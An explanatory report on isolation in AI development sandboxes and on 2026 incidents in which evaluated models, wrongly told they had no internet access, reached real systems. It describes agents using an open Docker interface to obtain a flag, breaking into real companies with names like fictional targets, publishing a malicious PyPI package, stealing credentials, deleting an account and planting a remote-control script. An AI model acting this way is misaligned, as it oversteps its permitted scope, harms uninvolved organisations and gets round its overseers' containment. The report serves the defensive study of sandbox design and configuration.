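# AI development sandboxes: claimed isolation, tested isolation and failures of configuration

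## What an AI sandbox is made of

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness reads that text, carries out any request in it, such as a command to run, and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what the code or agent inside it can reach. AI developers and outside testers use sandboxes so that agents can work without a person approving each step. In 2026, several of them learned that agents had reached real systems from sandboxes they had believed were isolated.

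Training and testing both call for a sandbox. During training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software reinforces whatever behaviour earned a reward. During testing, or evaluation, the model attempts a fixed set of tasks that measure its abilities. In both cases the agent needs a working computer, preferably a fresh one for each attempt, and it will run commands that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave each training or evaluation run in its research environment a separate container (a form of sandbox explained below) with a command shell, the Python programming language, a browser and the means to install software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that its main concern was accidental damage to infrastructure, and that some of its evaluations deliberately test whether an agent can break out.

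The model itself normally runs outside the sandbox, on the developer's servers. In Inspect, AISI's framework for running evaluations, the harness also runs outside and sends commands into the sandbox. The sandbox confines only what those commands do. AISI's guidance grades that confinement separately for the agent's tools, the protection of the host machine and the control of the network, and a sandbox can score well on one of these and badly on another.

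### Separation from the host machine

The host is the computer on which the sandbox runs. Every program on it depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. To open a file or send data, a program makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they share.

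The lightest kind of sandbox uses operating-system rules to limit which files an ordinary process may change and which network addresses it may contact. These rules barely slow the process, but it still runs on the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the code out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a sandbox of this kind for its coding agent, Claude Code. The version built into Claude Code applies only to shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and add-ons run directly on the host unless the user puts the whole program inside an isolation boundary.

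A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and gives it a private view of the machine. All other operating-system functions come from the host's kernel (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). Linux containers rely mainly on two kernel features, namespaces and control groups (Chandramouli, 2017, *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments*). Namespaces split the machine's files, processes, users and network connections into separate sets, so that a program in one container cannot list or address what belongs to another. Control groups cap the processor time and memory that a container can use.

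How well this isolation holds depends heavily on the settings. The hardened example in Anthropic's deployment guide removes the container's special kernel privileges, makes its main filesystem read-only, runs the agent as an ordinary user, and limits it to two gigabytes of memory and 100 processes. A container still runs without these options, but its isolation is weaker. Operators can also add gVisor, a program that sits between the container and the kernel and handles most system calls itself. With gVisor, pure computation runs at about normal speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and jobs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

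A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and divides the real hardware among them. An agent that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine would still need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to take over the host. Virtual machines used to be slow to start and use a lot of memory, but Firecracker, a stripped-down design, starts one in under 125 milliseconds with less than five megabytes of extra memory. AISI's toolkit includes virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

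### Network rules

Even the strongest virtual machine does not by itself keep an agent off the internet. If an agent inside one runs a command to fetch a web page, the machine's own kernel passes the request to a simulated network card, the hypervisor forwards it to the host's real connection, and the page comes back the same way, with every component working as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests with this arrangement, in which virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems while the testers deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's documentation ranks a virtual machine as the strongest form of separation and warns that any sandbox with a way out to the network can leak whatever the agent can read.

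Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. The standard way to control it is default deny, a rule that blocks all traffic except what the operator expressly permits. The list of permitted destinations is called the allowlist. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, requires default deny on contractors' systems for traffic in both directions. Default deny also makes omissions easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to list a destination, something stops working and someone reports it. Under a rule that permits everything except a list of forbidden destinations, a forgotten entry leaves a connection open with no visible sign of a problem.

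Operators often enforce the allowlist with a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that receives each request, compares its destination with the list, and forwards or refuses it. A weak setup relies on a configuration setting that directs programs in the sandbox to send their traffic to the proxy. Most programs follow the setting, but some do not. The built-in fetch function of Node.js, a common platform for running JavaScript, ignores it by default, so a program that uses fetch can bypass the proxy if the sandbox still has an ordinary network connection. The stronger design in Anthropic's guide removes the container's network interfaces and leaves a single channel, which ends at the proxy, so programs have no other route to the network.

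Where the rule runs also matters, because an agent that gains full control of a machine can rewrite a firewall on that machine. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, relies on six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* identifies two that run outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive such a takeover. OpenAI intended to control the network boundary of its research containers separately from the containers.

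A proxy that checks only domain names does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic, and it cannot detect whether an agent is downloading a file from a permitted site or uploading one to it.

### Credentials inside the boundary

A credential is a password, key or token used to verify the identity of whoever is making a request to a service. An agent with a credential in its sandbox can use it to access whatever the credential unlocks, provided the network allows the request. Operators can put credentials there without noticing. For example, a developer who gives an agent read-only access to a folder of code may also expose the settings files in that folder, which often contain database passwords and access keys. Read-only access doesn't protect these credentials, because the agent only has to read them to be able to use them.

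Anthropic recommends keeping credentials out of the sandbox. The agent sends a request without a credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds it before forwarding the request. For Claude Cowork, the company keeps the user's credentials in the host's key store and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights, which it can revoke without affecting the user's account. The agent can still misuse a service during the session, through the proxy or with the narrower token, but it cannot take the user's credentials and use them later.

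### The connections an agent needs

A sandbox with no outside connections would be useless for many tasks. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, as Claude Code does in several of the set-ups Anthropic recommends, it must contact the model over the network at every step. The allowlist must therefore include the address of Anthropic's API, and two other addresses if the user signs in through an account. In AISI's set-up, the harness runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox does not need this connection.

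A second need is for software packages, the ready-made components that programmers and agents install from public collections on the internet. OpenAI had its research containers fetch packages from internal copies, called mirrors, which it ran using a product named Artifactory, and did not let them contact the public collections directly. Some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. The company says it balanced security and usefulness by varying the strictness of the rules, because certain workloads were supposed to have no internet access at all while others needed limited browsing or packages.

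Each such connection is an exception to isolation, even when there is a good reason for it. A mirror has to get its packages from somewhere, and it is itself a complicated program that the agent can send requests to. Anthropic's engineers came to regard an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function it offers, including ones the operator never considered. An accurate description of a sandbox would therefore list its exceptions. A container that can reach only a package mirror has "no internet access" in the sense that it has no direct route to the internet, but that description omits the mirror, which is the part that most needs watching.

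The difficulty predates AI agents. *An Isolated Network for Research* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1996) describes a network at the University of California, Davis, where researchers ran attack tools and kept a database of security holes. The network had no connection to the internet, but the researchers had to bring in attack tools from outside, often emailed by system administrators who had found them on their machines. Bishop and Heberlein wrote that moving data in and out "contradicts the notion of 'isolation'". Their full paper, in the proceedings of NIST and NCSC's *National Information Systems Security Conference* (1996), sets out their compromise. Only trusted users could transfer data, using a removable disk that could be attached to a computer on the internet or to one on the isolated network, but never to both at once. The disk could hold no programs except those in transit.

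Bishop and Heberlein also planned for someone accidentally connecting the isolated network to the internet by plugging in the wrong cable. Procedure forbade this, but "not all mistakes can be prevented", so they gave the machine with the most sensitive files the same network address as one of the department's busiest servers. If the networks were ever connected, that machine would receive messages meant for the server and reject them, and annoyed users would report the fault to the system staff. After two years of use, Bishop and Heberlein knew of no leak.

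UC Davis' *Isolated Network Meeting* (1999), the notes of a June meeting, records that the disk "was not a good solution" and that a machine connected to both networks, with protection against attacks, would replace it. The group still had to test the firewall once the network was set up. Three years after the paper, then, isolation at Davis was going to depend on correctly configured software instead of an unplugged cable.

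### Tests of attack skill

Some sandboxes hold agents whose task is to attack other systems. In a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise that human competitors have long used, the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. A cyber range is a larger, simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises, with several machines that the agent must work through in turn. The agent needs the network to reach its targets, so the operator cannot remove it and must allow traffic within the range while blocking all traffic out of it.

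Developers normally protect a public model with classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block those that look like misuse. They switch these off for capability tests. OpenAI runs ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, without the production classifiers, and AISI has permission from developers to disable theirs. With the classifiers on, a low score might show only that they had blocked the attempt, and the developer would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past them or stole the model. Developers also need to know the model's underlying ability before they can judge how strong the classifiers should be.

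A model being tested for its skill at intrusion is instructed to break into something, yet it runs without a safeguard it would have in public use. The only defences left on the model's side are its training and its prompt. Anthropic's engineers observe that such defences influence what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do, so the sandbox has to supply the hard limit.

### Misconfiguration, zero-day and deliberate access

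When an agent in such a test reaches a real system, the cause may be a misconfiguration, a zero-day or deliberate access. Public accounts tend to call all three "escapes". A hypothetical test shows how they differ: an agent has to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's file server, and everyone involved expects it to touch nothing else.

- **Misconfiguration** is a setting that permits something its operators meant to forbid, with no software flaw needed. An engineer builds the test by copying the network settings of an older project, in which all egress was open. The agent looks up the fictional company's web address, finds that a real firm owns it, and starts attacking the real firm's server.
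- **A zero-day** is a software vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when somebody uses it. Here the engineer has set default deny correctly, with one permitted destination behind a proxy. The agent discovers that an absurdly long address makes the proxy skip its check, and gets out that way.
- **Deliberate access** is a connection that the operators opened on purpose. They want the agent to download a scanning tool, so they turn the internet on, and they neither restrict it to the tool's website nor tell the agent what is off limits. The agent downloads the tool and then tries passwords on a stranger's server.

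Chandramouli's container guidance makes part of this distinction by treating a vulnerability in the code and a faulty configuration as separate ways for an attacker to get in. A different safeguard would have helped in each case. Trying to load an outside web page from within the sandbox before the run would have exposed the copied settings. The flawed proxy would have correctly refused the same request, so only a further barrier behind the proxy, or somebody watching the traffic, could have stopped the agent there. Where access was deliberate, the page would have loaded as expected, and the missing safeguard was a decision about where the agent could go and what it could do online.

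## Why a sandbox can be called isolated when it is not

Operators usually describe a sandbox's isolation in a few words, such as "no internet access". Such a statement is an isolation claim, whether it appears in a prompt, a design document, a contract or a product description. The claim can be false even if the connection its author had in mind is blocked, because an agent can reach the internet through any machine that forwards its traffic.

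### Isolation as a claim about every path

A diagram makes the claim of isolation precise. Its points are the sandbox, its host, every internal service and every outside system. An arrow runs from A to B if A can send B a request that B will act on. The sandbox is isolated from an outside system only if no chain of arrows, of any length, leads from the sandbox to that system.

In the simplest useful example, a sandbox can connect to a package server, like the mirrors described earlier, and the package server can connect to the internet. The sandbox cannot connect to the internet directly, so an engineer who says that it has "no direct internet access" is right. But it can reach the internet through the package server, so it is not isolated. Cutting the sandbox off from the package server would isolate it, but the agent could then not install anything. Cutting the server off from the internet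 would also isolate the sandbox, but somebody would then have to bring in new packages by hand, as the researchers at Davis did with their removable disk.

A chain of components may give an agent a route out of the sandbox, and the components determine what the agent can do with that route. A package server that works as designed will fetch a package but refuse to load an arbitrary web page. The agent is then blocked by the server's software rather than by a missing connection, and a flaw or wrong setting in that software can remove the barrier. In July 2026, the network controls in OpenAI's research environment blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through the package server.

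A finished diagram is easy to check. An engineer marks the sandbox, then marks every point that an arrow from a marked point leads to, and repeats the second step until there is nothing new to mark. In the example, the engineer marks the package server in one round and the internet in the next. Getting the arrows right is harder. A sandbox, ten internal services and the internet make twelve points, with 12 × 11 = 132 possible arrows between them, and "no direct internet access" rules out only one. Drawing an arrow that does not exist wastes some time on investigation, but leaving out one that does exist may lead an engineer to conclude that an open sandbox is isolated.

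An isolation claim can also become false without anyone changing the sandbox. Suppose staff fill the package server by hand, so the sandbox is isolated. A year later, another team connects the server to the internet so it can update itself every night. The sandbox is no longer isolated, but its own settings have not changed, and anyone who reads them will find them correct.

### Evidence for an isolation claim

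Evidence for an isolation claim ranges from a person's unsupported statement to a test that operators repeat after every change. The table lists five kinds, weakest first.

| Evidence | What it supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person's word | Somebody believes that the sandbox is isolated | The belief may be out of date, or speaker and listener may mean different things by "isolated" |
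| A document | Somebody intended the sandbox to be isolated | Engineers may have built something else, or changed it since |
| The settings | The rules in force are meant to block the traffic | The software may treat a setting differently from what the operator expects, or another machine may provide a route |
| A test from inside the running sandbox | The connections that the tester tried did not work at that time | The tester may have missed a route, or somebody may open one later |
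| The same test after every change | Those connections do not work in the present set-up | The tester may have missed a route, or nobody may have noticed that something changed |

Assessors of US government systems gather these kinds of evidence under SP 800-53A Revision 5 (NIST, 2022), a handbook for checking whether security controls work. Its three methods are examine, interview and test (NIST glossary, *assessment method*).

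NIST defines an interview as a discussion with people in an organisation that helps an assessor understand something, clarify it or find further evidence. It is often the quickest way to learn why a connection exists and who asked for it. However, an interview misses whatever the person doesn't know, and the two people can mean different things by the same words without noticing. If an assessor asks whether a sandbox has internet access, an engineer who is thinking of the direct route may answer "no" in good faith, and the assessor may record the sandbox as isolated.

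To examine something is to inspect or study it without exercising it, and NIST's definition is broad enough to cover a policy document, a firewall's rules or a log. Documents are the weakest evidence of these, because reviewing them does not ensure that anyone has implemented the controls properly, "only that the direction and guidance exist", according to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. A prompt can also describe isolation that does not exist. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests, disclosed in July of that year, in which Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, although a mistake in an outside partner's environment had left the connection open.

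Settings are better evidence because the machine uses them. Under the technical guide, reviewers check that each firewall rule is still necessary, that staff have removed temporary rules, that default deny is in force, and that no rule lets traffic bypass another defence. Logs can show whether the rules work. If a sensor behind a firewall records traffic that the firewall should have stopped, the firewall is misconfigured. But a reviewer can overlook one bad line among thousands, and sees only the machines whose settings somebody thought to collect. In the package server example, a careful review of the sandbox alone would find nothing wrong.

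A test runs a system under specified conditions and compares what happens with what should happen. To test a sandbox, the tester runs a command inside it that tries to reach something outside. This is useful because the tester can detect an error without knowing its cause. Whether the cause is a bad default, a typing mistake or another team's change, the tester sees a page load that should not.

Tests can also miss weaknesses. NIST warns that their scope is often narrow because time is short, and that they are less likely than examinations to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, if an allowlist still contains a forgotten address from an old project, a tester who tries ten well-known websites will see all ten blocked, but a colleague who reads the list will quickly spot the extra entry. Similarly, a test of direct connections does not show whether indirect ones are blocked.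 The weaker kinds of evidence in the table are therefore still worth collecting, because a tester can learn from the settings which routes to try.

A system can be called "assessed" without having been tested. Under the fourth revision of NIST's SP 800-53A, organisations were not expected to use every assessment method on every control, and could choose the methods that would give enough confidence at the lowest cost. Even a test may cover only part of the system, because NIST's "basic" level of coverage calls for a representative sample. Sampling is useful for estimating how common a fault is, but it is a poor way to rule one out, and an agent needs only one open sandbox to get out. If one sandbox in a hundred is open, an assessor who picks ten at random will miss it nine times out of ten.

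Isolation can lapse, and the strongest kind of evidence in the table reflects this. A test result describes the system only at the time of the test, so any later change to the sandbox, or to anything it can reach, puts the result in doubt. NIST had federal agencies assess all their security controls before a system first went into use and continually after that. After the July disclosures, Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of its less restricted models to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

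### How configuration errors arise

Researchers counted configuration errors in ordinary computer systems long before anyone built sandboxes for AI agents. In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied user-visible failures at three large internet services: 61 at a portal, 56 at a content-hosting company and 21 at a service whose users mostly read data. Operator mistakes were the leading cause at two of the services, and network problems caused 76% of the failures at the third. At all three, more than half of the operator mistakes that led to failures were configuration errors, and at one nearly all were.

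Spare machines protected these services well against broken hardware but much less against operators' mistakes. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggest that this is because operators tend to work on files that affect all or much of the service. Most of the mistakes happened during routine changes, such as replacing hardware or upgrading software, and only a few while staff were repairing something else. Configuration remained a problem in much larger and newer systems. Li, Jia and colleagues (2021) report that configuration errors caused 16% of production incidents at Facebook.

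Some configuration errors come from a product's unsafe default settings. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common weaknesses in web software, gives the example of a cloud provider whose default sharing permissions expose a customer's stored data to others on the internet (OWASP's *Top 10 2017 A6* (2017)). A customer can expose a file just by storing it without changing those permissions.

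Handovers cause errors because one person often knows how a setting works and another knows what it is for. Li and colleagues say the essential difficulty is that people who change a setting may not know how the program uses it. At the portal in the 2003 study, an operator configured an email server to run without a program that looked up usernames, unaware that the server needed it to check who had sent a message. The server then silently discarded messages that users had posted to newsgroups.

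Software developers may blame operators for configuration mistakes. In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (2013), Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe telling the developers of several widely used programs about settings the software handled badly. Some replied that the manual already explained the point. The manual for MySQL, a database in the study, had 4,502 pages. Another developer wrote that people who adjust such settings "read the code."

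A test result may also no longer apply after a sandbox is handed over. A supplier may test a sandbox thoroughly on its own network, then give it to a customer who runs an exact copy on a network with different connections. NIST allows assessors to reuse a supplier's test results, but tells them to consider whether the product's configuration and surroundings match those the supplier stated.

Errors also build up as a system changes. For example, a team might open a connection for a one-day job and forget to close it. Large companies make so many changes that such errors are hard to prevent. Facebook's engineers have committed configuration changes thousands of times a day. Similarly, by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments for its models faster than its systems could check them. It also found that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to use the model's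 written reasoning as training material, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced other problems to messy code that had accumulated over time.

Anthropic then froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. The problems ranged from tasks that a model could cheat on to tasks that did not work at all, so that figure is not the share of sandboxes that were open.

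Many configuration errors lie outside the system that shows the symptoms. *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) analysed 546 real misconfigurations, 309 from a commercial storage product and 237 from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, between 21.7% and 57.3% of the errors involved settings outside the program under study, some on different machines. The study covered storage systems and servers, so its percentages cannot be applied to sandboxes, but they are good reason to doubt any isolation claim that rests only on the sandbox's own settings.

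### Why errors that permit too much survive

Staff tend to notice a rule that is too strict because it makes a task fail, but they can easily miss one that is too loose, such as a forgotten firewall entry, because the task still succeeds. Ordinary maintenance therefore removes strict errors much faster than loose ones. If engineers made ten errors of each kind in a hypothetical year, and staff fixed nine of the strict ones but only one of the loose ones, nine of the ten remaining errors would permit too much. A system that has run smoothly for years may therefore contain many rules that are too loose.

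The cases in the 2003 study fit this pattern. An outside company that provided one of the portal's services restricted which addresses could connect to it and accidentally shut out the portal's users. The cause was hard to trace, but staff had to find it because people could not use the service. At the content company, by contrast, a configuration problem stopped the tape backup of an internal database for a year and a half. Staff gave the repair low priority because a second machine still received a copy every night. Then the main disk failed, and later that evening an operator who did not know about the failure wiped the second machine. The database, which Oppenheimer and colleagues were using for their research, was lost completely. A missing backup, like an open network connection, goes unnoticed because it does not interrupt people's daily work.

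Software can make the problem worse by accepting a bad setting without a warning. Xu and colleagues built a tool that reads a program's source code, works out rules for its settings, such as the largest number allowed, and then breaks those rules on purpose. They ran it on a commercial storage system and six open-source server programs and found 743 cases in which the program did not show the operator which setting was wrong. In 378 of them the program silently changed the value, and in 221 it silently ignored the value. The other 144 involved a crash, an early exit or a function that visibly failed.

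One of these programs was Squid, a web proxy of the kind operators use to enforce an allowlist. Squid treated every on/off option as "off" unless its value was "on". An operator who wrote "yes" or "enable" to switch on a protective option would have left it off and received no message. A colleague reviewing the file would probably also have read "yes" as "on" and approved it. Squid's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

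Other errors stay hidden because the program does not use the setting until something unusual happens. *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage* (2016) reports that such latent errors caused 75% of a large American storage company's most severe configuration problems. These errors often concerned backup, load balancing and other functions that matter most when something else has already gone wrong. Similarly, if no agent ever tries to reach the internet, a missing rule to block access produces the same results as a working one.

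Automatic checkers catch only some of these errors. A checker can flag a value that breaks a rule, such as a word where the program needs a number. In the sample that Yin and colleagues studied, between 38.1% and 53.7% of the mistakes in individual settings were of this kind. The rest were wrong values that broke no such rule. Xu and colleagues likewise found that in 18% to 38% of real cases, depending on the program, the setting met its formal requirements but did not do what the user wanted. A firewall rule that permits all traffic is valid, so a checker could identify it as an error only if someone had specified that the sandbox should be closed.

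A test can supply that knowledge, because the tester has to state the expected result in advance. Oppenheimer and colleagues examined 40 of the portal's failures for techniques that might have prevented them or limited the harm. They found that more testing of the running service could have helped in 26 cases, more than any other technique. They favoured testing the live system partly because separate test machines tended to be set up slightly differently from the real ones.

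These studies are limited because they drew mainly on failures that somebody had noticed and reported. Oppenheimer and colleagues left out security incidents because the three services did not record them consistently. Many of the errors in the 2011 sample came from a company's customer-support records and from online forums where users had asked for help. A firewall left open for years without complaint would not appear in either source. The research firmly supports the claims that configuration errors are common and that programs often accept them silently. It does not measure how many errors allow too much access for each one that allows too little, and its sources would tend to undercount those that allow too much.

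Detected flaws are not always repaired either. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been. The company also searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, although none led to the compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

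### An open management interface in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test in which one error blocked access that an early version of the o1 model should have had, and another gave it access it should not have had. In this capture-the-flag task, the model had to break into a program running in a separate container, but a bug in the test infrastructure stopped that container from starting. Unable to connect, the model scanned the network for a fault. It did not find its target, but it found the management interface of Docker, the software that ran the containers on the host virtual machine. A misconfiguration had left this interface open to the model, which used it to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the flag.

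Operators would normally notice a broken container, since a task that nobody can solve produces a run of failures. Here, the open interface let the model succeed anyway. Anyone who looked only at the score would have seen a solved task and missed both the broken target and the open interface. In the diagram's terms, the open interface was an arrow from the model's container to its host's controls that OpenAI had not intended.

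The model got no further than the host virtual machine. OpenAI had not relied on the containers to separate the model from the host, and it kept each host apart from its other systems, so an error in one layer did not give the model a route to the outside. In its later report on the finished version of o1, OpenAI wrote that it had not observed similar behaviour in its cybersecurity tests. This is reassuring about the model but weak evidence about the sandbox, because the tests would not reveal an open interface if the model never looked for one.

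## The open internet connection in Irregular's test environment

The open management interface in the o1 test led no further than one virtual machine, because OpenAI had put other barriers behind it. Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet from Irregular's test environment through an open connection that had no such barrier behind it, and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. All four developers had hired Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, as an evaluation partner, an outside organisation that builds or runs tests of a developer's models.

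### How the tests worked

Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, according to its August 14 post *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The problem arose in one of its most sophisticated sets of tests, which measured whether a model could plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Each exercise simulated an organisation's network and gave the model an objective inside it.

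The fullest public record of what the agents did comes from Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, covers three incidents, and in September Anthropic added a fourth, from January. The four incidents comprise seven runs, all capture-the-flag tasks. In each run, one model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no person replying to it and without the classifiers that guard the public versions.

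Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. However, the test machines, which Irregular ran, did have internet access. According to Anthropic, neither company knew of the open connection until late July, when Anthropic searched its old transcripts.

The prompts also did not specify the scope of an exercise, meaning the systems and actions it permits. Irregular says that the instructions for one exercise gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, but according to Anthropic nothing in the prompt limited where the model could look for the flag. A model that failed at those addresses could keep searching elsewhere without breaking any written rule.

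### A fictional company with a real namesake

In one of Irregular's exercises, a dishonest employee at a medium-sized company wants data from its production database, which serves its customers. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and did not notice that it matched a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs of this exercise.

Anthropic studied the most aggressive of the four in detail. The model had to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. It took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a live web application run by a real company with a nearly identical name. Because its container had direct internet access, the model could attack the application immediately.

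Over about the next 150 actions, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the application's users, read other user data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It lost access when the company's server stopped responding. In July, Anthropic had reported that the four runs extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and had called this the most serious impact it found. The deleted account and altered records appeared only in the September report.

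OpenAI (2026) disclosed a very similar case on August 4, six days after Irregular told it about the problem. Its models had also been told that they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited what appeared to be a basic weakness in that domain's website. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

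OpenAI did not say which model this was. Its post names GPT-5.6 Sol only for a separate incident at AISI, where testers had deliberately turned on internet access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models also involved in Irregular's tests.

Models from different developers may have attacked the same company. Irregular wrote that different models had targeted the domain and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. Opus 4.7 also found accounts in the real application with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. If so, several AI agents intruded on a small company with weak security while looking for a flag that was never there. In another case, a model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and obtained credentials that somebody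 had posted publicly.

Irregular has given more than one reason for the matching name. It blamed "human oversight", but also said that its usual background check had missed the domain because it was not widely known. One of its lessons was that somebody can register a matching domain after the designers have finished an exercise. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these reasons imply different causes: a failed procedure, an unavoidable limit and an accident of timing. He added that one of Irregular's remedies, continuously rechecking its exercises, directly addresses only the timing problem.

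A better second check could also find an older domain that the first check missed. Looking up a domain takes seconds and works as well for obscure sites as for famous ones, so obscurity is a weak excuse for missing an exact match. Near matches are harder to find because a designer has to think of the variants an agent might try. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" and ".example" for uses like this, and nobody can register domains under them. These endings make an exercise look less realistic, however, and an agent with a search engine could still find a real company by its name.

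### A package that nobody had registered

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was attacking another fictional company when it found setup instructions for new developers. They included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Nobody had registered a package under that name, so anyone with an account on the real PyPI could claim it. The model decided to publish a malicious package there and wait for the fictional company's computers to install it.

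By then the model could already reach the internet. Anthropic says the model got through at about the 30th of nearly 1,900 actions, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. It then spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. At one point it tried unsuccessfully to find money to pay for a phone number.

The package stayed online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in their own sandboxes to check them for malicious code. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

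The model had not targeted this company and had no information about it. A package on a public registry can affect anyone who installs it, whereas a name collision exposes one particular company. In this case, the first to install the package were firms that expect new packages to be dangerous, and one of them still lost credentials.

Anthropic finds it plausible, but is not sure, that the exercise's designers intended models to solve it by publishing a package. If they did, the exercise needed either a simulated registry or a connection to the real one. To write down which one it needed, the designers would have had to decide before any model ran whether the environment would have internet access.

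### Targets that stopped responding

In the other two incidents at Anthropic, the agent lost its target and looked for another. One involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release. It was working through a gateway on machines that, contrary to the prompt, had internet access. A timer in the environment shut these machines down after 24 hours, and the run continued without them.

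The model then used the open route to look for its target elsewhere. According to Anthropic, it scanned about 9,000 targets. It focused on the network addresses next to its old target, reasoning that one of them might hold the flag. These addresses belonged to unrelated organisations. The model tried to enter several of their systems and got into one, where it downloaded files and left a script for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

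In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut itself off by giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run with a command meant for that purpose, but the command failed because of a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's own harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

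Unable to stop, the model explored its environment and found the same way out that the internal research model would later use. It entered a third party's machine and used a password it found there to gain administrator rights. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier, and read one individual's personal information. The run ended when the model reached its token limit.

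As in the o1 test, one error blocked something that should have worked, and another allowed what should have been blocked. Anthropic's staff could have noticed the broken command in January, because the model's eight requests to stop are obvious in the transcript. Anyone who read that transcript would also have found the open connection. The internal research model's written reasoning gives the date as June 2026, which suggests that the same route was open about five months later.

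### Meta and Google

On August 5 Meta confirmed that an unreleased version of its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular. The news site The Information got the story from people familiar with the matter. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had changed that company's internal systems and that an error in setting up the sandbox had let it reach the internet.

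EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) includes a few more details that Meta gave later. The test took place in early July. The model exploited a vulnerability, accessed information and changed a website's database, and Meta's security team later reviewed more than 10,000 records of its activity. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the task as a capture-the-flag exercise and asked about containment, detecting unusual activity, and how Meta decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Meta has not said why the model targeted this company.

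Google's case came to light last. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag test in May from which Gemini models entered the systems of three companies, reportedly without retrieving any information. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not have to tell the public. It confirmed the incidents in mid-September, after the press had found out.

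Irregular then said that the breaches at all four developers came from the same issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode is therefore evidence about how developers manage suppliers, rather than about the models' abilities, as four separate losses of control would have been. This seems right as an account of how the agents got onto the internet. The shared cause also means that one supplier's mistake exposed every customer that used the environment, and that none of the four had checked the connection well enough to find it.

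### Where each chain could have broken

Each intrusion Anthropic described required an open connection to the internet. A false claim of isolation, the lack of a defined scope and a trigger that sent the agent outside the test environment made it more likely that the agent would use that connection against a real target. The table lists one check for each case that would have prevented the intrusion.

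| Model | What sent it outside | Its route to the internet | A check that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had almost the same name as the target | Directly from its container | Trying to load an outside page from that container |
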